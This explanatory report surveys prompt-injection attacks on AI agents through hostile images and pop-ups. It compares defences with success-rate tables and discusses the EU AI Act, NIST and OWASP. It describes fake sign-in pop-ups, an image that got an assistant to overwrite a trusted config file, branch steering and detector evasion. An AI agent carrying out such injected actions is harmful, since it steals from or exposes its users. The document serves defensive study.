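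The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate results for coding environments and graphical interfaces. VentureBeat reported that the attack never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two settings differ in other ways too, so images may not explain the whole gap.

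If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a success rate of 86% after ten attempts. The actual rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. An average success rate can therefore hide a few tasks on which an attacker nearly always succeeds.

The number of attempts also matters for the newer results. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made the attacker's tool call 6% of the time when the attack used a library of ready-made wordings, and 47% of the time after the full search for better wording. Testing with the ready-made wordings alone would have understated the attack's success rate about eightfold.

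Like the zeros in the FARE tests, Anthropic's zero is compatible with a higher true success rate, up to about 2.3% if each of the 129 browser scenarios was a single independent trial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Warnings, blurring and text extraction

An operator who can't retrain the model can still change its input. Chen and colleagues tested seven ways of doing this on images they had already tuned to force a tool call.

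Two of the measures were warnings in the operator's instructions. One told the model to treat all text in images as data, and the other told it to use a tool only if the user asked for it in their current message. Two more measures made the text in the image less clear, one by heavy JPEG compression and the other by halving the resolution and enlarging the image again.

The remaining three used text extraction. A second model, GPT-5-mini, read the image first and passed any text in it to the main model, which also received the image. In the filtered versions, GPT-5-mini left out anything that looked like an injected instruction. In the unfiltered version, it passed on all the text, and the operator placed a reminder that the text was untrusted both before and after it.

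| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning: image text is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning: use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halved resolution | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered text and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered text between reminders | 21% | 6% | 5% |

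No measure brought the attack's success rate near zero on all three models. The warning about tools worked fairly well on Claude and Gemini but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but left the success rate at 57% on Gemini. An operator therefore can't assume that a defence which works on one model will work on another, or will keep working after an upgrade.

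Filtering the attacker's sentence out of the extracted text did worse than the reminders because the main model still received the image, which contained the sentence. An operator could withhold the image, but then the model would lose everything in it that isn't text, and an attacker could try to fool the model that extracts the text.

These results also make the defences look stronger than they are, because Chen and colleagues tuned the images on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. In research on text, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human experts, they got past all 12, including defences that had appeared robust against fixed attacks.

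### Detectors and ordinary-looking pop-ups

A detector inspects each page and raises an alarm before the agent acts. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do this from the user's task, a screenshot and the page's code. The researchers started with about 177,000 examples of harmless and hostile pages, then added examples in which the attacker addresses the detector itself, for instance by telling it that the page is safe. Finally, they used another model to search for attacks that the detectors missed, and trained the detectors on those too.

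In the WARD paper's tests, both versions of WARD caught every attack in four collections made by other researchers. False alarms occurred on about 0.25% of steps during ordinary browsing. Even when an attacker had ten tries per case and could learn from each failure, the attacks got past WARD in at most 5.62% of cases.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues got very different results in their pop-up tests, which use AdaptiveVPI, a set of 360 pages based on ten real websites. The pop-ups may ask visitors to sign in again, confirm that they are human or allow notifications. The button leads to a harmful download, a fake sign-in form or a page that asks for permissions. The pop-up doesn't mention this, and the button's address appears only in the page's code.

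The tests covered two kinds of agent, both running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One worked from screenshots alone, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker revised the pop-up separately for each defence. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm.

| Defence | Screenshots only: fixed / adaptive attack | Screenshots and page elements: fixed / adaptive attack |
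|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% / not tested | 89.3% / not tested |
| Warning to ignore pop-ups | 98.7% / 99.3% | 91.9% / 94.8% |
| Examples of careful reasoning in the prompt | 36.9% / 69.8% | 90.9% / 95.2% |
| WARD, larger version | 91.5% / 96.1% | 87.0% / 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3% / 78.3% | 15.9% / 80.6% |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 60.9% / 88.3% | 70.4% / 74.1% |

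The agent was nearly as easy to fool with no defence and no adaptation, so the average success rate of about 92% under adaptive attack reflects the small model's weakness more than the attackers' skill. Adaptation made a large difference only where a defence had worked against the fixed pages. The finished pages also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues did not test leading commercial models as agents, and such models may well be harder to fool. However, the same small model wrote the attacker's revisions, and a better one might have found stronger attacks.

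WARD can have a near-perfect record elsewhere and still fail almost completely on the AdaptiveVPI pop-ups because Cao and colleagues trained it mainly to recognise content that steers an agent towards a harmful goal. The AdaptiveVPI pop-ups contain requests that legitimate websites make every day. Several other defences also stopped nearly all attacks in an older collection of pop-ups in which the harmful task was explicit.

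SnapGuard's good results against the fixed pages were partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from a check that measures a page's visual complexity, not whether its requests are deceptive, and plain borders in the test screenshots happened to trigger that check.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained the larger WARD model on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0% for both kinds of agent, but the detector raised alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the agent with screenshots only and 76.7% for the other agent. If alarms were independent, the screenshot-only agent would get through a task with three harmless pop-ups without an alarm only 23% of the time, and the other agent about 1% of the time.

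The 0% probably doesn't cover attackers who adapted to the retrained detector either, because the comparison figures for the original WARD match those for the fixed pages. A real sign-in notice and a fake one can have the same words, so a detector that judges by wording must either miss some fakes or block some real ones. To do better, it needs other information, such as whether the button leads to an address that belongs to the site.

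### Checking and limiting what the agent does

DeAction compares each action the agent proposes with the user's task. It was fairly good at stopping the agent from allowing notifications or installing a browser extension, since neither was related to finding a cheap television. Signing in is harder to judge because many legitimate tasks require it. On harmless pages, DeAction also interrupted the agent that was given page elements in 43 of 60 runs, but the other agent in only 5 of 60. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues replaced DeAction's original model with a small one, which may have made it less accurate.

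Limits on permissions can stop an attack even if no model notices it. In the OpenClaw experiment, an image got the assistant to overwrite a configuration file that the assistant later treated as trusted. If the operator had made that file read-only for the assistant, this attack would have failed whatever the image contained. A password manager can also help. If it fills in a password only at the correct web address and never reveals it to the agent, the agent can't type it into a fake form.

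Spending limits are less helpful against small thefts. The fraudulent site in Zscaler's tests asked for $3, which most limits would allow. Requiring the user to confirm each payment would catch it, if the user sees the real recipient and amount. A summary written by the agent isn't good enough, because the attacker may already have misled the agent. Frequent approval requests also annoy people, who may stop reading them.

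Confirmation is easiest to add when an agent uses tools with clear names. Software can recognise a command to send an e-mail and hold it until the user agrees. An agent that operates a screen issues only clicks and keystrokes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. In a browser, software can check the web requests a click triggers, but desktop programs have no equivalent point for checking everything.

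A rule also has to cover the outcome the user wants to avoid, not only one way of reaching it. Blocking the checkout button does little to prevent an unwanted purchase if the agent can still place the order by e-mail.

### Planning before the model sees the screen

A more thorough approach keeps outside material away from the model that decides what to do. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It has three parts:

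1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside material, and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. A second model reads the outside material and returns only the values that the program asks for, such as a date or an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program.

An instruction hidden in an e-mail can't add a step, because the planner never reads the e-mail and the second model can't change the program. But the attacker may still be able to corrupt a value the program uses, such as the address it sends something to, so CaMeL also restricts where data from each source may go.

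This is difficult to apply to an agent that operates a screen, since such an agent normally looks at the screen before every step. To avoid this problem, Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it expects might arise. At each branch, the second model describes the screen, another call checks the description against a condition such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the software follows the matching branch. An average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for the simpler tasks on which CaMeL was first tested. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

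The defence made the agent much less useful. Foerster and colleagues report that leading models keep up to 57% of their performance, but this figure counts the best of five attempts at each task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, it solved 56.9% with the defence when given five attempts and only 28.4% when given one. The defended agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

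In return, an attacker can't make the agent do anything that isn't in the plan, and the user or another program can inspect the plan before it runs. But the attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent takes by putting misleading content on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice in an advertising banner. Since nearly every plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, the agent clicked the banner and went to the attacker's site.

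Two extra checks, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second vision-language model for its opinion, each stopped some attacks, but fake notices and advertisements with computed perturbations still got through. Attacks are harder when the attacker has to predict a specific plan or mislead the second model several times in a row, as with a transfer of funds. The guarantee is therefore most useful where the possible damage is greatest, as long as the plan contains no easy way to cause it.

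### Letting the agent look at part of the screen

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, tried to keep the protection without requiring the agent to plan everything in advance. Their system covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders, so the planner can see the site's own buttons and fields but not the reviews, messages or advertisements. It then plans one action at a time:

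next action = f(trusted part of the screen, g(untrusted part of the screen))

The function g specifies what information the system may take from the untrusted part, and f specifies how the system may use it. The planner must fix both functions before any model reads the untrusted part.

Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. Here g returns the text of the review, and f types it into the description field. If the review contains an instruction to use the title field instead, the agent copies that instruction into the description with the rest of the review.

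After deciding correctly what to do, the agent must find the right place to click, and a misleading advertisement could lead it to click the wrong field. Secure-CUA therefore uses the covered screen for this step too. Choudhary and colleagues note that the earlier extension of CaMeL may still expose this step to hostile content, as the fake cookie notice showed.

They ran 400 tasks on copies of four websites, five times each with three leading models. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, almost as many as the same agent without protection (55.12%). The extension of CaMeL completed 13.17%, about a quarter of the unprotected agent's total, close to what Foerster and colleagues found with a single attempt. None of these runs included an attack, and the case for Secure-CUA's safety depends on a proof. The experiment shows that the protection need not make an agent much less useful.

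The proof depends on the software correctly identifying which parts of the screen a stranger controls. In their experiments, Choudhary and colleagues trusted everything from the website's developer and nothing from third parties. This works when a malicious reviewer posts on an honest shop's site, but not when the shop itself is malicious. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for instructions aimed at AI systems and found that site operators had placed about four fifths of them. An agent that browses freely would have to treat most of those pages as entirely untrusted, which leaves very little trusted content for the planner.

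Separating planning from reading also gives little protection to a user who only wants to know what an image shows, because a model still has to read the image, which may mislead it.

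## Which systems need these defences, and who should provide them?

Schlarmann and Hein wrote that "any deployed" model "should" have countermeasures, but did not explain how strong a requirement they meant. This could be engineering advice, a duty that companies owe their users, or a case for a law. The advice is easy to accept, since thinking about hostile images before a release takes little effort. A duty or a law needs more support, because someone has to pay for the defences even in products that would hardly ever harm anyone.

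### Four systems

Four imaginary products show how much the need varies. A photo sorter runs offline on its owner's laptop and files pictures into albums. A captioning aid describes whatever a blind user points a phone at. A hospital image reader drafts findings from scans. A browser agent shops and answers messages while logged in to its user's account.

| System | Strangers' images | What a wrong output can lead to | Who might catch it |
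|---|---|---|---|
| Offline photo sorter | A few, such as downloads | A photo in the wrong album | The owner, eventually |
| Captioning aid | Many: signs, labels, web photos | The user acts on a false description | Often nobody |
| Hospital image reader | Scans from outside practices | A missed tumour | A clinician, if not too trusting |
| Browser agent | Some on almost every page | A payment or a leaked message | Often nobody until it is too late |

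The photo sorter has little need for a defence. But if an update lets it delete photos it classes as duplicates or share albums automatically, a hostile image could cause it to delete or expose photos the owner values. The need for a defence therefore depends on the product and its permissions, and can change while the model stays the same.

The captioning aid shouldn't rank near the bottom just because it can't click or pay for anything, since its user may cross a road relying on its answer. However, few of the many strangers' images it reads are likely to be hostile, because few people gain anything by misleading a random blind pedestrian. The motive for blackmailing a hospital or stealing through a browser agent is much more obvious.

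The earlier cost-benefit formula can give a rough threshold. Dividing it by the total number of images gives the share a of images that must be hostile before a defence pays for itself:

a > c / (s × h × r)

Here c is the cost of the defence per image, s the share of attacks that succeed without it, h the harm per successful attack, and r the fraction of those successes it prevents. Suppose a defence costs a tenth of a cent per image and prevents 80% of successes, and half of all attacks would otherwise succeed. If a misfiled photo does 10 cents' worth of harm, the defence is worth its cost only if at least one image in 40 is hostile. If a hijacked agent loses $500, one in 200,000 is enough. These inputs are invented, but harms can differ this much between products, so these two need different levels of protection.

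### One minimum for every model?

The best argument for a common minimum standard of defence is that a developer often can't know which products will use its model. Buyers also can't inspect the protection themselves. Without a minimum, a company that skips the defences can offer a faster and cheaper product than one that pays for them.

But no single technique would help all four products. An encoder trained to resist small pixel changes would give the captioning aid some protection, but it would not protect a browser agent from fake sign-in notices. It might also lose the faint detail that a hospital reader needs. A technical minimum for all four products would have to be so mild that it achieved very little, because one strict enough for the agent would burden the photo sorter for no benefit.

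That is a weaker argument against a test shared by all developers. Each developer could measure how its model responds to hostile images from third parties, publish the results separately from those for jailbreaks, and list the uses that the test did not cover. A test protects nobody by itself, and an operator may ignore the results. But testing costs far less than retraining, and an operator who wants to connect a model to an inbox needs the information.

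### Would the effort be better spent elsewhere?

Sceptics can point out that attackers have easier methods than altering images, and the record of real incidents partly supports them. In August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models for the third time in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns, so it is weak evidence of how often attacks occur.

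The objection is a good reason not to spend heavily on defences against invisible perturbations. It is a weaker reason to ignore hostile images in general, because some of them are among the easiest attacks to carry out. In tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary-looking pop-up with a download link got an undefended agent to request the file in all 180 runs, without any change to individual pixels. Limits on permissions also stop attacks that arrive as text, so restricting what an agent can buy is useful even if criminals never switch to images.

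Another objection is that a more resistant model makes more mistakes on ordinary images, so all users get worse results in exchange for protection that few will ever use. People who buy insurance accept a small, certain loss to avoid a large, rare one, but the photo sorter's users face no large loss. An operator could limit the extra mistakes by sending only outside images through the resistant encoder and using the ordinary one for the user's own photos. However, the operator would need to know where each image came from, and a user may upload a picture that a stranger made.

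A partial defence can also make people careless. Suppose it cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 5%, and a reassured operator then connects the agent to a bank account, which raises the average loss per successful attack from $20 to $1,000. The expected loss per hostile image rises from $10 to $50, so the defence leaves users worse off. But if the operator had planned to connect the account anyway, the expected loss without the defence would have been $500. The risk of carelessness is a good reason to publish results against adaptive attackers and to decide on permissions as if the defence might fail, but not to leave the defence out.

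### When nearly every alarm is false

As with AVERT, most of a detector's alarms will be false if attacks are rare enough. If a share π of pop-ups is hostile, and a detector flags a share t of the hostile ones and f of the harmless ones, then the chance that an alarm is real is

P(hostile | alarm) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The WARD detector that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained on their own attack pages caught every attack in their test (t = 1). Its false-alarm rate, f, was 38.9% for an agent that works from screenshots alone. If one pop-up in 10,000 is hostile, the detector will flag about 3,890 harmless pop-ups for each hostile one, so an alarm has a 0.026% chance of being real. Even if one pop-up in 100 were hostile, there would be about 39 false alarms for each true one.

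The harmless pop-ups in that test closely resembled the attacks, which may have inflated f. But the retrained detector also flagged 42% to 46% of harmless pop-ups from an older collection. Before retraining, it flagged only 1.1% of the harmless pop-ups in the main test but missed nearly all the attacks.

How much this matters depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If it asks its user each time and the user needs ten seconds to check, the user will spend almost 11 hours checking alarms for each attack caught. Few people would keep that up, and Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may turn off safety mechanisms altogether.

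Even a poor detector can be useful if its alarms instead trigger a second automatic check, such as whether the button leads to an address that belongs to the site. If this check recognised the attack and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the harmless pop-ups passed to it, about four false alarms would remain for each true one. The real error rate may be higher, because many legitimate sites send visitors to another company's address to sign in.

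Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. Shi and colleagues did this with altered photos, and ordinary image processing did little to stop the attack. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, it succeeded 78.4% of the time on unprocessed images, 71.2% after JPEG compression and 61.4% after smoothing. Spending limits and read-only files avoid the problem because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

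### When the alteration protects someone

Some people alter their own images to defend themselves against AI, and a countermeasure might undo their protection. The best-known tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, come from the University of Chicago. Users have downloaded them more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

Someone can download about 20 works by an artist and, in less than 20 minutes, train an image generator to imitate the artist's style, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). The paper presents a tool, also called Glaze, that artists can use to add a small perturbation to a picture before posting it. The perturbation moves the picture's vector towards a different style. The picture looks almost the same to people, but a generator that trains on many such pictures learns the wrong style. The researchers surveyed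 more than 1,100 members of the art community, and 93% of the artists rated the protection as successful.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes altering pictures to make unauthorised training costly, as a deterrent to companies that ignore artists' requests not to collect their work. This works because even a huge training collection contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. With fewer than 100 altered pictures, the researchers could control what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading image generator of the time, drew for a chosen word, so that it drew a cow when asked for a car, for example. The damage affects every user of the generator, including people who never copied anyone.

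Both tools work on models that train on the picture, so a vision-language model can clean a picture before describing it without defeating them, as long as the operator discards the cleaned copy. The conflict begins if the operator keeps that copy for training or sets out to strip the protection. *LightShed* showed in 2025 that the protection can be stripped. According to the University of Cambridge, the method detects that a picture has been altered, uses publicly available examples to learn what the alteration looks like, and then removes it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) concludes that tools like Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection".

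A company that trains a generator could use the same detector to leave the pictures out of its training data. That would both respect the artist's wishes and protect the generator's users from poisoned data.

Privacy perturbations are harder to accommodate because they act when a model reads the image, as hostile perturbations do. In the ProAda study of October 2026, Bai and colleagues changed photos by up to 16/255 so that a model would answer intrusive questions with "Unknown" and ordinary ones as usual. The search for these changes took 1,650 steps, each of which pushed the answer to an intrusive question towards "Unknown". Every ninth step also pulled the answer to an ordinary question back towards the original. The search used only 20% of the intrusive questions and 5% of the ordinary ones, but the effect carried over to most of the rest.

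The protection is narrow, however. The researchers computed it using BLIP-2, an older open model. When they showed the same photos to LLaVA-1.5, only 10.4% of the answers to intrusive questions changed. Simple image processing also weakened the protection on BLIP-2. Rotating the photo reduced the share of "Unknown" answers from 93% to 62%, and blur or noise reduced it to about 80%. An operator who adds noise to every image to protect honest users would therefore unintentionally weaken this protection.

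ProAda also can't adjust for who is asking. The researchers' list of intrusive questions about receipts includes one about the total paid. A stranger may have no business asking that, but a blind customer has good reason to ask it about their own receipt.

Other researchers want to stop models from working out where a photo was taken. *GeoShield* (2025) presents perturbations for this purpose and reports that earlier ones generally failed when changes had to be small. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which includes tests on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, treats purification, the defence that redraws an image, as an obstacle for privacy tools. One suggested response is to account for purification when searching for a perturbation. That would make the privacy tool an adaptive attack on a defence that protects honest users, and criminals could use the same technique.

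Two papers describe ways to reduce the conflict. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes a tool that replaces visible clues to a photo's location with misleading ones. Even a model with a resistant encoder will read the misleading clues as they appear, but they may also mislead honest viewers. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) proposes perturbations that can be reversed to recover the original photo exactly, so its owner could share a clean version with people they trust.

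A model's developer usually can't tell protective perturbations from hostile ones by looking at the pixels, since both are computed to force an answer. Leaving the model vulnerable to both for the sake of privacy would expose every honest user, while protecting the photo's owner against only a few models. It makes more sense to close the weakness and have the model decline questions about a stranger's health or home address, whether or not the photo has been perturbed. This would also protect people who have never heard of ProAda. The photo's owner would then have to rely on the developer's goodwill, which a perturbation doesn't require, but a snooper who can choose among many models can already get around the perturbation.

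### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A sensible way to divide the work is to ask who can prevent each harm most easily and whether they have a reason to do so. The candidates are the developer, the operator, the user and the platform hosting the image, such as an image site, marketplace or advertising network.

| Party | What it can do cheaply | What it can't do | What it probably loses after an attack |
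|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train and test once for many products | Know every product's permissions | Reputation and customers |
| Operator | Limit permissions, hold payments for approval | Retrain a closed model | Customers, perhaps refunds |
| Hosting platform | Vet advertisers, remove reported images | Police sites it doesn't run | Very little |
| User | Refuse unnecessary access | See a faint instruction or perturbation | Money, privacy or health |

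The developer is usually best placed to prevent false descriptions. The captioning aid, for example, has no permissions to limit, and its user can't check the picture. Training also spreads the cost across users. If protecting a model with 100 million users cost $10 million, that would be 10 cents per user. Double-checking answers for a minute a week would instead take each user 52 minutes a year.

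The operator can usually prevent harmful actions more effectively, and with less effort, than the model's developer can. For example, the operator of a shopping agent knows that it has no need to change passwords and can block that action without retraining the model. A hospital could require outside practices to sign their scans digitally, so that software can detect any change made in transit. This would not stop someone at the practice from altering a scan before signing it.

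A hosting platform sometimes has information that the agent lacks. For example, an advertising network could check the address behind a pop-up's button before showing the pop-up to anyone, while an agent that works from screenshots has no access to that address. But such checks don't help when the site's operator is the attacker. Platforms that recompressed every upload to destroy hostile perturbations would also damage the ones that artists and private individuals add to their images for protection.

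Users often lose the most from hostile images, though they can do the least to prevent the attacks. One remedy would be to make operators refund these losses, which would give them a reason to restrict permissions before an attack. Users might then become careless, though operators could still ask them to confirm large payments. Refunds also work better for stolen money than for a missed tumour, and operators can't refund losses that nobody traces back to an image.

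### What the law requires and what is only advice

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the kind of legal duty Schlarmann and Hein had in mind. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples, defined as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. That definition seems broad enough to cover written instructions as well as altered pixels. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, and solutions need only suit the circumstances and the risks.

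It does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, largely because the technical standards weren't ready (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Cooley, the second group includes medical devices, and systems intended for public authorities have a separate date of 2 August 2030.

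Of the four products, the hospital reader is the most likely to count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and software that sorts job applications. A general shopping agent resembles none of these, and neither does a captioning aid, unless regulators treat it as a medical device. The Act's categories depend on a system's purpose, so a browser agent that reads strangers' images and has access to its user's money probably still falls outside Article 15. The same agent might fall within it if an employer used it to sort applicants.

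The developer of the underlying model may have separate duties. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. analyse Article 15 together with Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They identify shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those that machine-learning researchers use. Until standards make that connection, companies may struggle to know which tests would satisfy the law.

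In the United States, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is advisory. It provides common terms to inform later standards and describes ways to reduce the risks. It is intended for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. That includes developers and operators, but not ordinary users. Cisco, which employs one of the co-authors, lists the proposed measures against attacks through third-party content as training with human feedback, input filtering, and a second model or interpretability tool to detect attacks.

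OWASP's list is also voluntary, and an operator who ignores it breaks no law. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks "excessive agency", roughly the danger of giving a system more power to act than it needs, third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Limiting that power suits the browser agent better than a general demand for robust models, because the agent's operator can remove a permission today without waiting for a better encoder.
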